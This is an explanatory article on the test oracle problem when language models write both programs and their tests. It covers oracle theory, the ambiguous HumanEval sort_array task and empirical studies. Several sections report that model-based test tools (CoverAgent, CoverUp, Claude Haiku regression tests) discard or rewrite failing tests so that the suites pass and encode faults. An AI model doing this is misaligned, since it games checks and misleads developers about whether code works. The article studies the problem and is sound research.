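# The test oracle problem when language models write both the code and the tests

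## What a passing test shows

A unit test is a small check on one piece of a program, most often a single function. It has two parts: an input, and the value that the function should return for that input, which programmers call the expected output. Someone who has just written a function to square a number might test it with the input 3 and the expected output 9. In Python the whole test fits on one line:

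```python
assert square(3) == 9
```

The interpreter, the software that runs Python code, calls `square` on 3 and compares the result with 9. The test passes if the two are equal and fails if they differ or the function crashes. The procedure doesn't depend on why the programmer wrote 9. If the programmer had typed 6 by mistake, the interpreter would have compared the result with 6 in the same way, and a correct squaring function would have failed.

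Language models now write both functions and their tests, often from the same description of the task. Because writing tests by hand is expensive, *CODET* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to produce 100 candidate programs and up to 500 tests for each benchmark problem. A program passed a test if it ran without errors and its output matched the test's expected output.

A test of this kind compares what a program outputs with somebody's answer about what it should output. Anyone can find the actual output by running the program, but this gives no information about the correct output, which depends on what the person who set the task wanted. When a model has written the expected output, the test checks the program against the model's answer.

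### One task, two readings

A short programming exercise from HumanEval shows that the two questions can have different answers. OpenAI released HumanEval to measure how well language models write code. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval* describes 164 handwritten Python problems, each with a function signature, an English description, a solution and several unit tests.

The exercise is to write a function named `sort_array` that takes a list of non-negative whole numbers and returns a sorted copy. The order is ascending if a sum, written in the description as "sum( first index value, last index value)", is odd, and descending if it is even.

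The trouble is in the phrase for the sum. On one reading the function adds two numbers, the value at the start of the list and the value at the end. On another it adds everything from the first value to the last. Chen and colleagues, whose method for choosing among candidate programs ranked the add-everything programs first on this task, give the two end values as the correct understanding. A solution in *Explain-then-Translate* (2023), a paper on translating programs between languages, follows that reading in a single line:

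```python
return [] if len(array) == 0 else sorted(array, reverse=(array[0]+array[-1]) % 2 == 0)
```

The original description also contains four worked examples, which *RFG* (2025), a paper on diffusion language models, reprints in full. The table gives both sums for each example.

| Input | First plus last | All values | Result if the function adds the ends | Result if it adds everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
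| `[]` | none | 0 | `[]` | `[]` |
| `[5]` | 10 | 5 | `[5]` | `[5]` |
| `[2,4,3,0,1,5]` | 7 | 15 | ascending | ascending |
| `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]` | 8 | 21 | descending | ascending |

Only the last example distinguishes between the readings. Its expected output, `[6,5,4,3,2,1,0]`, is descending, so the task's author meant the two end values. Without that line, a reader would have only the wording to interpret the task from. Chen and colleagues removed all such examples from the descriptions before giving them to their models, to avoid exposing real test cases.

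In a list of two or more values, the total is the sum of the ends plus the sum of the values in between, so the total and the sum of the ends are both odd or both even whenever the middle values add up to an even number. The middle values add up to 8 in `[2,4,3,0,1,5]`, where the readings agree, and to 13 in `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]`, where they disagree. A list of two values can't separate the readings because it has no middle. Neither can a list whose values are all the same, because it looks identical in either order. Among longer lists of random numbers, about half separate the readings.

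### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's behaviour on an input is right. In a unit test, the oracle is usually the expected output. *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018) divides the oracle's function into two steps: predicting the outcome and comparing the program's output with the prediction. Almost all the difficulty is in the prediction, since the comparison is easy to automate and takes one line of code.

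*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of research up to 2012 by Barr, Harman and colleagues, credits William Howden with introducing the term in 1978. Around 1980, Elaine Weyuker pointed out that the theory of testing rested on the assumption that an oracle was always available, when often none was. Her standard case was a program written to find an answer nobody has yet, which leaves testers with nothing to compare the output with. She called such programs non-testable, but observed that a tester can often see that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, gives the example of the cosine function, whose values always lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 for the cosine of 72 must be wrong.

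The oracle problem is the difficulty of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues contrast it with the problem of generating test inputs, which researchers had spent nearly four decades automating, with much success. None of those advances helped anyone check the resulting outputs.

To say how good an oracle is, the survey introduces an ideal one to measure it against. The "ground truth" oracle, written *G*, gives a verdict on every piece of observed behaviour, and its verdict is always right. Outside trivial cases nobody can actually have *G*. A real oracle, written *D*, may be wrong, and it may have no verdict at all on some inputs. For a piece of behaviour *a*, meaning an input together with what the program did in response, the survey defines two properties:

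- *D* is sound if *D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*). Whatever the oracle accepts is in fact right.
- *D* is complete if *G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*). Whatever is right, the oracle accepts.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An oracle that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither oracle is useful for testing.

For a task with one right answer, let *r* be the right output for some input and *e* the output that a unit test expects. The test accepts only *e*. If *e* = *r*, the test is sound and complete on that input. If *e* ≠ *r*, it is neither, because it accepts the wrong output *e* and rejects the right output *r*.

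When a task allows several right answers, an oracle can be incomplete even if it is sound. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, describe an oracle that accepts only 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the program's purpose. They think oracles are usually unsound in practice, because an oracle often checks only some of a program's outputs and misses errors in the rest. An oracle must be sound to support the conventional wisdom they quote, that testing may be imperfect but at least shows the program to be correct on the tests that were run.

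In Staats and colleagues' framework, a program is correct if it meets the specification, meaning the true requirement. They distinguish this from any document that tries to state the requirement, which may be flawed. The `sort_array` description is such a document. A program can fit one defensible reading of it and still not do what the task's author wanted.

### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle gets its information. The largest group, 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, in which someone states the required behaviour in a formal language and a tool checks the program against that statement. A program can also contain small pieces of specification as assertions, which are conditions that must hold whenever execution reaches them. Barr and colleagues trace assertions back to Alan Turing, who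 thought that the tester and the developer should be different people and should communicate through assertions. The main obstacle is that most programs have no formal specification. Writing one also doesn't remove the ambiguity in `sort_array`, because whoever writes the formula for the sum has to pick a reading first. If they pick the wrong one, the oracle will reject correct programs.

Derived oracles, with 245 publications, take their information from existing material related to the program. An earlier version of the software can supply expected outputs for a new version. So can a second program that other people wrote independently for the same task, which Davis and Weyuker called a pseudo-oracle. The survey also includes metamorphic relations, which are rules that link a program's outputs on related inputs, and documentation in ordinary language. An expected output that a language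 model works out from a task description fits best under documentation. Barr and colleagues warn that such texts are often partial and ambiguous because they are meant for human readers, not for logical reasoning.

Implicit oracles (76 publications) need no knowledge of the task. They rely on facts that hold for nearly all software, such as that a crash is almost always an error. This makes them very easy to apply, since a tester can run a program on millions of random inputs and wait for a crash. But an implicit oracle can't check anything specific to a task, and on `sort_array` it can even rank a worse program above a better one. A program that follows the description but doesn't handle the empty list will crash when it looks up `array[0]`. A program that wrongly adds all the values gets 0 for the empty list, returns an empty list and doesn't crash.

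The remaining 56 publications cover cases where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. Much of this work tries to reduce the effort this takes, for instance by shortening tests or choosing inputs that people can recognise. For `sort_array`, the effort would be asking whoever wrote the task one question. The survey's account of a crowdsourcing experiment suggests that judging the output is harder for people without the task writer's knowledge. Pastore and colleagues sent test outputs to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and found the approach feasible, but the workers needed enough documentation of the code to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

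### Right and wrong code, right and wrong tests

The program and the expected output can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. A program is right here if it does what the task requires on every input.

| Code | Expected output | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Passes |
| Right | Wrong | Fails |
| Wrong | Right | Fails if the code goes wrong on this input, passes if it does not |
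| Wrong | Wrong | Passes if the code returns the same wrong value, fails otherwise |

When people see a test pass, they think of the case where the code and the test are both right. The table lists two other combinations that also produce a pass.

Failures are also ambiguous. When correct code fails a wrong test, the interpreter reports a mismatch just as it would for a real bug. The survey makes this point about DAISTS, an early system that compared programs with formal equations. A disagreement meant that the program or the equation was wrong, and somebody had to find out which. A programmer who assumes that the test is right will break correct code to make it pass. For example, a test that expects ascending order for `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]` would push the programmer to change a correct `sort_array` so that it adds all the elements instead of only the first and last.

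Wrong code can pass a correct test when the input does not expose the error. A program that adds all the numbers in the array passes three of the four examples in the `sort_array` description, although their expected outputs are correct. Running more tests does not necessarily help. Staats and colleagues construct a program that runs in a loop and should output, at each turn, the number it received the turn before. A faulty line doubles each number as the program stores it. The inputs are integers from −49 to 50, so there are 100 possible one-turn tests. The program passes all of them because its first output is always 0. A single two-turn test, chosen at random, catches the fault with probability 0.99, missing it only when the first input is 0, since twice 0 is still 0. The 100 one-turn tests are also certain to reveal the fault if the oracle checks the stored number as well as the output.

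For `sort_array` the remedy is simpler, because the readings give different outputs for about half of all longer random lists. A program that adds every element would pass tests on ten such lists, with correct expected outputs, roughly once in a thousand attempts.

That calculation depends on the expected outputs being correct. The program below is adapted from Chen and colleagues' example of the wrong reading, and the test beneath it follows the same reading.

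```python
def sort_array(array):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(array)):
        total += array[i]
    if total % 2 == 0:
        return sorted(array, reverse=True)
    else:
        return sorted(array)

assert sort_array([2, 4, 3, 0, 1, 5, 6]) == [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6]
```

The values add up to 21, which is odd, so the program sorts in ascending order. The author of the test added the same values and wrote down the ascending list as the expected output, so the test passes. The task requires the descending list, so the code and the expected output are both wrong, and they agree because both are based on the same misreading. The correct reading and the misreading do produce different outputs for this input, so the test would have failed if its expected output had been right.

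A wrong program can also pass a wrong test when their mistakes are unrelated. *RFG* prints a `sort_array` program by the model LLaDA Instruct that correctly adds the two end values but reverses the rule, sorting in descending order when the sum is odd. On `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]` the ends add up to 8, so the program returns the ascending list and passes the mistaken test above. It would fail a test on `[2,4,3,0,1,5]`, where the correct reading and the test's misreading both call for ascending order and the program returns descending order. Such coincidences happen easily in `sort_array` because a program that sorts at all can return only two lists, so any two wrong answers to the same input are identical. In a task with many possible outputs, unrelated mistakes usually produce different values and the test fails.

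Testing more inputs would soon reveal the error in LLaDA's program, even to a tester who mistakenly adds everything, because the two mistakes give different results on some lists. More inputs would not help that tester catch a program that also adds everything, because each expected output would come from the same sum the program computes, so every new test would pass.

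## How language models write expected outputs, with and without seeing the code

A language model writing a unit test can get the expected value, which goes after the `==`, in two ways. It can apply the rule in the task description to the input it has chosen, or it can follow the code under test and write down what that code would return. The finished test looks the same either way. Chen and colleagues had their models work from the description without seeing any candidate program, but many tools for writing tests show the model the code.

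Suppose a model testing `sort_array` picks the input `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]`. Working from the description, it may take "sum" to mean the sum of the two end values and expect the descending list. If it sees the mistaken program, which adds every value, it can trace the loop and expect the ascending list instead. This can happen even if the model would have read the description correctly without seeing the code. The test then repeats the program's mistake, so it passes.

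Mathews and Nagappan (2024) give a shorter example in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*. The function below should add two numbers, and the tests are three of the five that GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, wrote for it.

```python
def find_sum(a, b):
    return a + b + 1

assert find_sum(1, 2) == 4
assert find_sum(0, 0) == 1
assert find_sum(100, 200) == 301
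```

Every expected output is too high by 1, which matches the `+ 1` in the code, so all three tests pass. All three would fail if a programmer deleted the `+ 1`. The function had no description beyond its name, and Mathews and Nagappan concede that someone might want this behaviour. But a model given only the name would be very unlikely to give 4 as the sum of 1 and 2.

### Removing the tests that fail

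Models often write tests that don't run or that expect the wrong result. To remove these, many test generators run each new test on the current program and keep it only if it passes. This works as intended only if the program is correct, because the generator also removes any test that fails by exposing a fault in the program.

Mathews and Nagappan examined two tools that work this way. Both aim to raise coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute. CoverAgent discards failing tests and tells the model not to write similar ones. CoverUp sends the failure details back to the model and asks it to repair the test, which can be worse. If `find_sum(1, 2)` wrongly returns 4, a correct test that expects 3 fails, and the easiest repair is to change the 3 to a 4.

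The researchers ran both tools, with GPT-4o as the model, on 287 faulty programs that students submitted in an introductory Python course at the National University of Singapore. They intercepted the tests that the tools threw away. For comparison, they ran Copilot, which writes tests without executing them. They then ran all the tests on each faulty program and on a correct solution.

| Faulty program | Correct solution | Copilot | CoverAgent | CoverUp |
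|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 194 | 470 (discarded) | 400 (discarded) |
| Fails | Fails | 66 | 1,296 (discarded) | 235 (discarded) |
| Passes | Passes | 15 | 116 | 29 |
| Passes | Fails | 12 | 171 | 62 |

The top row counts the tests that would have revealed a fault, and CoverAgent and CoverUp deleted all of theirs. Among the suites they kept, 59.6% of CoverAgent's and 68.1% of CoverUp's asserted the faulty behaviour and failed on the correct solution. Copilot's share was only 4.2%, but most of the difference arises because the other two tools discard failing tests. Of Copilot's 27 passing suites, 12 (44%) asserted the faulty behaviour. CoverUp produced no suite for 196 of the programs because its repairs never led to a passing one.

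Mathews and Nagappan also tried the tools on a few faults from real projects. For more than three years, the Morse code table in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, was missing the initial dot in the code for the digit 1. Both tools discarded the tests that encoded a 1.

### Tests before the code and tests after it

Filtering only matters once a model has written some tests that fail, and faulty code in the prompt can stop the model from writing them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured this on 470 Python tasks from three collections, HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. They chose tasks for which at least one of their models had written a wrong program, and had each model write tests from five prompts. A test counted as accurate if the correct solution passed it.

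| What the model saw | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 78.3% | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Description and correct code | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Description and wrong code | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| Correct code | 64.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| Wrong code | 57.2% | 46.1% | 37.6% |

These are averages over 11 models of the time: GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Llama 3 8B, CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, StarCoder2 7B and Codestral 22B. Adding correct code to the description improved accuracy little, while wrong code lowered accuracy by between 21 and 29 percentage points. When the prompt contained wrong code, including the description as well made practically no difference. The size of the drop varied a great deal between models. On HumanEval, wrong code lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 82.3% to 76.2% and Llama 3 8B's from 68.5%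 to 26.9%.

Huang and colleagues gave every model the same wrong program for a task. In ordinary use, the program is more likely to be one the model has just written. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied that situation with five newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

They began by collecting faulty programs. Each model wrote ten solutions to every task in three benchmarks: HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to HumanEval; MBPP, with 974 short beginner-level tasks; and BigCodeBench, with 1,140 harder tasks that draw on 139 software libraries. The researchers ran the solutions on the benchmarks' own tests and kept those that returned a wrong output at least once. They excluded programs that crashed and programs that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any testing would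 catch those. If several programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests. The final programs often passed many more than half of the tests.

The model then wrote tests in one of two settings. In the code-first setting, the conversation contained the request for a program, the faulty program as the model's own reply, and a request for tests. In the test-first setting, a new conversation contained only the task description. The researchers let the model repair tests that didn't compile, but they didn't remove tests that failed, so filtering can't explain the results. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct solution.

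Test-first suites detected about 25% of the faults and code-first suites about 14%. The table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell from its test-first result when the model could see the faulty code. The middle column gives results for a single prompt containing the description and the code, with no earlier conversation.

| Model | Code-first conversation | Description and code in one prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt with the code |
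|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 18.2 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 15.2 | 14.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 10.7 | 9.5 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. The columns average 12.7, 13.2 and 14.4 points, although the paper's summary gives 11.7 for the conversation and 13.4 for chain-of-thought. As in the earlier study, the description hardly helped once the code was visible. Suites written from the code alone detected 1.9 points fewer faults than suites written from both the code and the description, and the difference was not significant for any model.

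The "code-first" and "test-first" settings differed in whether the model could see the program, not in whether the program was written first. In the test-first setting, the faulty program already existed, but the model wrote the tests in a new conversation that didn't include it. A developer who asks for the program first could presumably get the same benefit by requesting the tests in a separate conversation.

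Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, didn't remove the effect, and for GPT-4.1-mini the loss grew. Having the model summarise the code first, or answer questions meant to expose mistakes in its draft tests, did no better. Even with their built-in reasoning switched on, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost more than 10 points in the conversation. All of the special prompts included the code, so the experiment doesn't show whether chain-of-thought prompting would help a model that works from the description alone.

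Konstantinou and colleagues checked some other explanations for why test-first suites detected more faults. These suites were not larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 when it had the code and questioned its own drafts, but the smaller suite detected more faults. Coverage was above 95% for nearly every model and prompt. The researchers also counted how often a test *triggered* a fault, which happens when the faulty program and the correct solution give different outputs on the test's input, whatever output the test expects. Test-first suites often triggered the fewest faults but detected the most. Their advantage therefore seems to come from the expected outputs, though the researchers did not grade those directly.

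On MBPP, the researchers replaced the descriptions with deliberately vague or incomplete versions. Tests written from these versions alone still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the faulty code.

A detection rate of 25% is still low. The researchers had selected faults that few tests expose, on tasks that the same model had already got wrong at least once. Some test-first suites will have missed a fault because no input reached it, and others because the model repeated its mistake about the task.

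The five models are all small or mid-sized, so we can't assume these rates hold for the strongest models of late 2026. The two studies also give conflicting evidence on whether faulty code affects more capable models less. In the 2024 experiment, it affected GPT-4 far less than Llama 3 8B, but in 2026 GPT-4.1-mini lost more than twice as many points as Llama 3.3 70B in the code-first conversation.

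### Right inputs with wrong expected outputs

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, looked more closely at the difference between triggering and detecting a fault. They used the same five models and collected 6,066 faults, each triggered by fewer than a quarter of the available tests. Some of the faulty programs came from descriptions that an earlier study had deliberately made ambiguous or incomplete.

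Each test suite came from a large pool of model-written tests and reached the full coverage the pool allowed. On average, the suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the coverage measure, but detected only 1% to 2%. So when a suite triggered a fault, its expected outputs nearly always failed to reveal it.

The researchers then kept the inputs that triggered a fault, hid the code, and had a model write new expected outputs from the description. Detection rose most for GPT-5-mini on BigCodeBench, from 1.0% to 28.6%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same benchmark, it rose only from 2.4% to 4.0%. The gains appear only in suites chosen by mutation testing, which selects tests for their ability to catch small artificial edits to the program. For suites chosen by line or branch coverage, the reported rates are identical before and after. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the inputs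 staying the same, but the inputs also stayed the same in the mutation suites, where detection rose. The 28.6% figure is better evidence that hiding the code can help than of how much it helps.

### When the code is the only description

Sometimes there is no task description, and hiding the code would leave the model with nothing to work from. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, tested this case on 36 real faults from open-source Java projects. For each fault, they took a test known to expose it, deleted the assertions and asked StarCoder and a 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini to write new ones. The new assertions counted as accurate if the completed test failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one.

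The models were accurate 40.7% of the time when given only the incomplete test. Adding the faulty method changed almost nothing, but adding the whole class that contained it raised accuracy to 53.6%. Much of that gain came from more assertions compiling, 76.3% instead of 49.4%, once the prompt showed which methods existed. The gain is therefore weaker evidence against hiding the code than it first appears. Among assertions that compiled, accuracy fell from about 83% to about 70%, but this comparison is loose because the two percentages cover different sets of assertions, and the ones that compiled without any context may have been easier.

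Code can also contain descriptions of its intended behavior. One of the faults was in a constructor from jsoup, a library for processing web pages. The comment above it reads "Deep copy an existing Safelist to a new Safelist", meaning that later changes to the original must not affect the copy. The faulty code let the two share data. A model would write the right assertion if it relied on the comment, but the wrong one if it traced the code.

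Chain-of-thought prompting did badly here as well, with 31.1% accuracy against 54.6% for a plain request. Its assertions compiled less often, and the accuracy gap was smaller among assertions that did compile, at 70.0% against 81.0%.

### Regression tests that lock in a fault

A regression test uses the current code's output as the expected output, so that programmers notice when a later change alters what the code does. Tools such as EvoSuite for Java and Pynguin for Python were producing regression tests before language models took over some of the work. These tools run the code and copy its output into the assertion. This is a sensible way to protect code that already works, but it can't find a fault in the version that supplied the output.

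*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens when a developer submits a faulty change, has a model write regression tests for it and accepts the tests without checking them. The study used 145 past pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from three large Python libraries: SciPy for scientific computing, Qiskit for quantum computing and pandas for data analysis.

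The researchers injected small faults, such as a different comparison operator or an altered constant, in and around the functions that each pull request changed. They generated 60,780 faults, each in its own copy of the code, and discarded every one that the project's existing tests caught. To exclude edits that didn't change the code's behaviour, they also discarded faults that a model failed to expose in eight attempts with the correct and faulty functions side by side.

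Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote the regression tests. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it and the differences between them, but never the correct version. It had up to six turns to produce a test that ran the changed lines and passed. Regression tests are usually accepted only if they pass on the current code, but a test that passes on faulty code can't reveal the fault. To find out which tests this condition discards, Charoosaei and colleagues also kept those that were still failing after the sixth turn.

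This gave 16,416 pairs of a fault and a test. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code.

| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforces the fault (passes on faulty code, fails on correct code) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Reveals the fault (fails on faulty code, passes on correct code) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
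| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced a fault outnumbered tests that revealed one by between 3.5 and 6.5 to 1. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio is partly a result of requiring tests to pass, since the model spent its six turns trying to get rid of failures. An ordinary tool would have deleted all of the revealing tests. The exact shares are also uncertain. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the share of enforcing tests is wide, from 8.4% to 26.2%, because a few pull requests account for many of them. Still, 92 of the 145 pull requests had at least one enforcing test.

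In one SciPy example, the injected fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so the default call to the function raised an error. The generated test asserted that this call should raise an error. Depending on the project, 37% to 57% of the enforcing tests expected an error of some kind.

The researchers followed 2,480 of these pairs through the later history of each project. At every pull request, they injected the same fault into the new version of the code and ran the test again, for up to 49 pull requests and 14 months. By the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the code that contained the fault. The test came to detect the fault in only seven pairs, all in pandas.

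High persistence was expected, because neither the fault nor the expected output changed during the simulation. It is more informative that ordinary development seldom interfered. The projects' own tests, which grew over the same period, caught the fault at some point for 36.3% of the pairs in SciPy but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. In a further simulation with up to 24 faults in the code at once, the other faults made a test stop accepting its own fault in at most 0.37% of runs.

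An enforcing test causes harm when somebody corrects the fault. The test then fails on the corrected code, and a developer who trusts the test will put the fault back in.

The injected faults were artificial, and real ones may behave differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that wrote the tests. Charoosaei and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that more capable models might enforce faults more often because they would better follow the instruction to make the test pass. They recommend taking expected outputs from specifications or pull request text, and reporting a failing test as a possible fault instead of repairing it.

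### Expected outputs from requirements alone

In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eisty (2026) had models work from written requirements for ten real faults from the Lang project in Defects4J, a collection of historical Java bugs. For each fault, they compared the code before and after the fix and described the intended behaviour in plain language. The models received this requirement and the method's name and signature, but not the source code or any example of an input with its output. They then had to write Java code that could check new cases.

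The researchers wrote their own judging code for each requirement and measured how often the models agreed with it. DeepSeek-V3 was the most accurate at 89%, followed by Llama 3 70B at 87%, Qwen3-Coder 480B at 84%, Gemma 3n at 71% and Mistral 7B at 66%. Every model except Gemma 3n agreed with the requirement slightly more often than with the project's implementation, by 2 to 3 points. That gap is too small to support strong conclusions about the models, because the researchers' own code agreed with the implementation only 95.8% of the time.

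The results depended heavily on the behaviour. Every model handled a time zone lookup perfectly but did poorly on a rule that chose a number's type from its count of decimal digits. One language model's ratings of how ambiguous each requirement was did not predict accuracy, but with ten requirements and a single rater, only a very strong relationship would have shown up.

Ma and Eisty call the study a pilot. The models also had an advantage they wouldn't have in most projects, because the people who wrote the requirements had already seen the correction and knew which detail mattered. Someone who describes a task before the program exists may leave out the detail that the program later gets wrong.

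### Predicting an output by writing a second program

The models in that study wrote code that could produce a verdict for any input, rather than stating expected outputs one at a time. The same idea can supply individual expected outputs for test output prediction, the task of finding the right output from a description and an input without access to a correct program.

*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways for a model to produce a test's expected output. The model can state the output directly. It can also write a program from the description and run it, as an earlier method called TestChain does. The interpreter then does the calculation correctly, but any bug in the program carries over into the expected output. Or the model can write pseudocode, an informal outline of the steps, and trace it by reasoning. This avoids coding errors, but the model can make mistakes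 in a long calculation. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo wrote a correct outline but got the wrong answer because it counted two zeros in 2245047, which has only one.

DuET combines running a program with tracing pseudocode. It collects ten outputs from each method and takes a majority vote. A method's votes count double if all ten of its outputs agree. Han and colleagues tested DuET with GPT-4-Turbo on 442 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests.

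| Method | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Stating the output, one attempt | 65.8% |
| Stating the output, majority vote | 74.2% |
| Running generated programs, majority vote | 75.5% |
| DuET | 81.1% |

DuET's headline gain of 13.6 points is over a published score of 67.5% for a single attempt. Its gain over other methods that vote is 5.6 to 6.9 points, and some of that may come from DuET voting over twenty outputs while the others vote over ten. A different combination of two methods, running programs and having the model trace them, reached 77.4%.

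On a more recent subset of 76 problems, Han and colleagues separated the cases by whether the generated program was right. When it was right, running it gave the correct output every time, and tracing pseudocode did so 86.7% of the time. When it was wrong, running it gave the correct output 39.4% of the time, and tracing pseudocode did so 53.9% of the time. DuET was close to the better method in both cases, with 97.3% correct when the program was right and 51.1% when it was wrong.

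Han and colleagues recognise that an error in the pseudocode could affect both methods, since the model also drafts pseudocode before it writes a program. They respond that DuET generates many separate drafts and that the two methods tend to go wrong in different ways. This protects against errors that vary from one draft to the next, such as a miscounted digit or a forgotten sort, but not against a misreading that most of the drafts share. If a model usually takes "sum" in the `sort_array` description to mean the total of the whole list, most of its programs and traces will produce the ascending list for `[2,4,3,0,1,5,6]`, and the wrong output will win the vote.

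## Choosing a program by agreement between generated code and generated tests

CodeT, the method of Chen and colleagues, uses agreement to choose among whole programs, whereas DuET votes on one expected output at a time. CodeT looks for a large group of candidate programs that behave alike and pass many of the generated tests. It needs no training, and nobody has to supply an expected output.

### How CodeT scores programs

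The model first writes the candidates, at a setting that makes its answers vary. CodeT then prompts the same model for tests. The prompt contains the description and the function's header with the body left blank, followed by a comment about checking the function and a line that starts with `assert`. The model completes that line and often adds more assertions. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 completions per task and kept at most five valid assertions from each. With OpenAI's Codex models, this gave about 400 tests per task.

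CodeT then runs every program on every test and records the results in a pass/fail table, with one row per program and one column per test. Programs with identical rows go into the same group. A group together with the tests it passes is a consensus set, and it scores

number of programs × number of tests passed.

CodeT returns a program from the set with the highest score. If the score were simply the number of programs in the set times the number of tests they pass, five programs that pass only one test would score the same as one program that passes five. Chen and colleagues thought that passing more tests should count for more than agreeing with more programs, so in the experiments they replaced the number of programs with its square root.

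The method assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and at random. It also assumes that wrong programs tend to fail in different ways, so two of them will rarely pass exactly the same tests by chance. If correct programs all behave alike and wrong ones differ, the largest consensus set should contain the correct programs.

As with DuET's drafts, independently sampled programs and tests can still share a misreading. If a model misreads a description 70% of the time, about 70% of its programs and 70% of its tests will follow the misreading. The second assumption then fails because the shared misreading, not chance, makes these wrong programs agree.

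### Four programs and five tests

*B^4* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing a program as a statistical problem. Its small example has four programs and five tests for a function that should add two numbers. Programs 1 and 2 and tests 1, 2 and 3 are correct.

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 (wrong) | Test 5 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
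| Program 2 (correct) | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 3 (wrong) | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Program 4 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

A selection method has access only to the passes and failures, not the labels. The simplest rule, MaxPass, takes the program that passes the most tests. It picks program 3, which passes four tests, over the correct programs, which pass three each. CodeT finds three consensus sets. Programs 1 and 2 with their three tests score 2 × 3 = 6, program 3 scores 1 × 4 = 4, and program 4 scores 1 × 2 = 2, so CodeT picks a correct program. If the score uses the square root of the number of programs, the result is much closer, 4.24 against 4.

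A third approach runs all the programs on a set of inputs, groups those that return the same outputs and picks from the largest group. It doesn't use the expected outputs. Grouping by output can separate programs that have identical pass/fail results, because two programs may fail the same test with different outputs. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, used this kind of clustering.

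Grouping programs by their outputs is fairly reliable. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, but tests will usually reveal a difference that matters. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) shows that if two programs disagree on a share δ of possible inputs, *m* random inputs all miss the disagreement with probability (1 − δ)^*m*. For programs that disagree on 1% of inputs, 500 random inputs miss the difference less than 1% of the time. Matching outputs show that the programs in a group behave alike, but not that they behave correctly.

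### A Bayesian score

CodeT's formula is a rule of thumb. Chen, Hong and colleagues looked for the best possible rule for someone who sees only the table. They consider every possible combination of correct and incorrect programs and tests, calculate how probable each combination is given the table, and choose the most probable one.

They assume that all correct programs pass exactly the same tests, namely the correct ones. This leaves only a few accounts to compare, one for each consensus set. They also assume that each remaining result depends only on whether that program and that test are correct. The model then has four unknown parameters:

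- the chance that a program is correct;
- the chance that a test is correct;
- θ₁, the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test;
- θ₀, the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

Nobody knows these values for a new task, so the method averages over them, giving more weight to values it treats as likely in advance. The Beta function makes the averages easy to calculate:

B(*a*, *b*) = ∫₀¹ *x*^(*a*−1) (1 − *x*)^(*b*−1) d*x*

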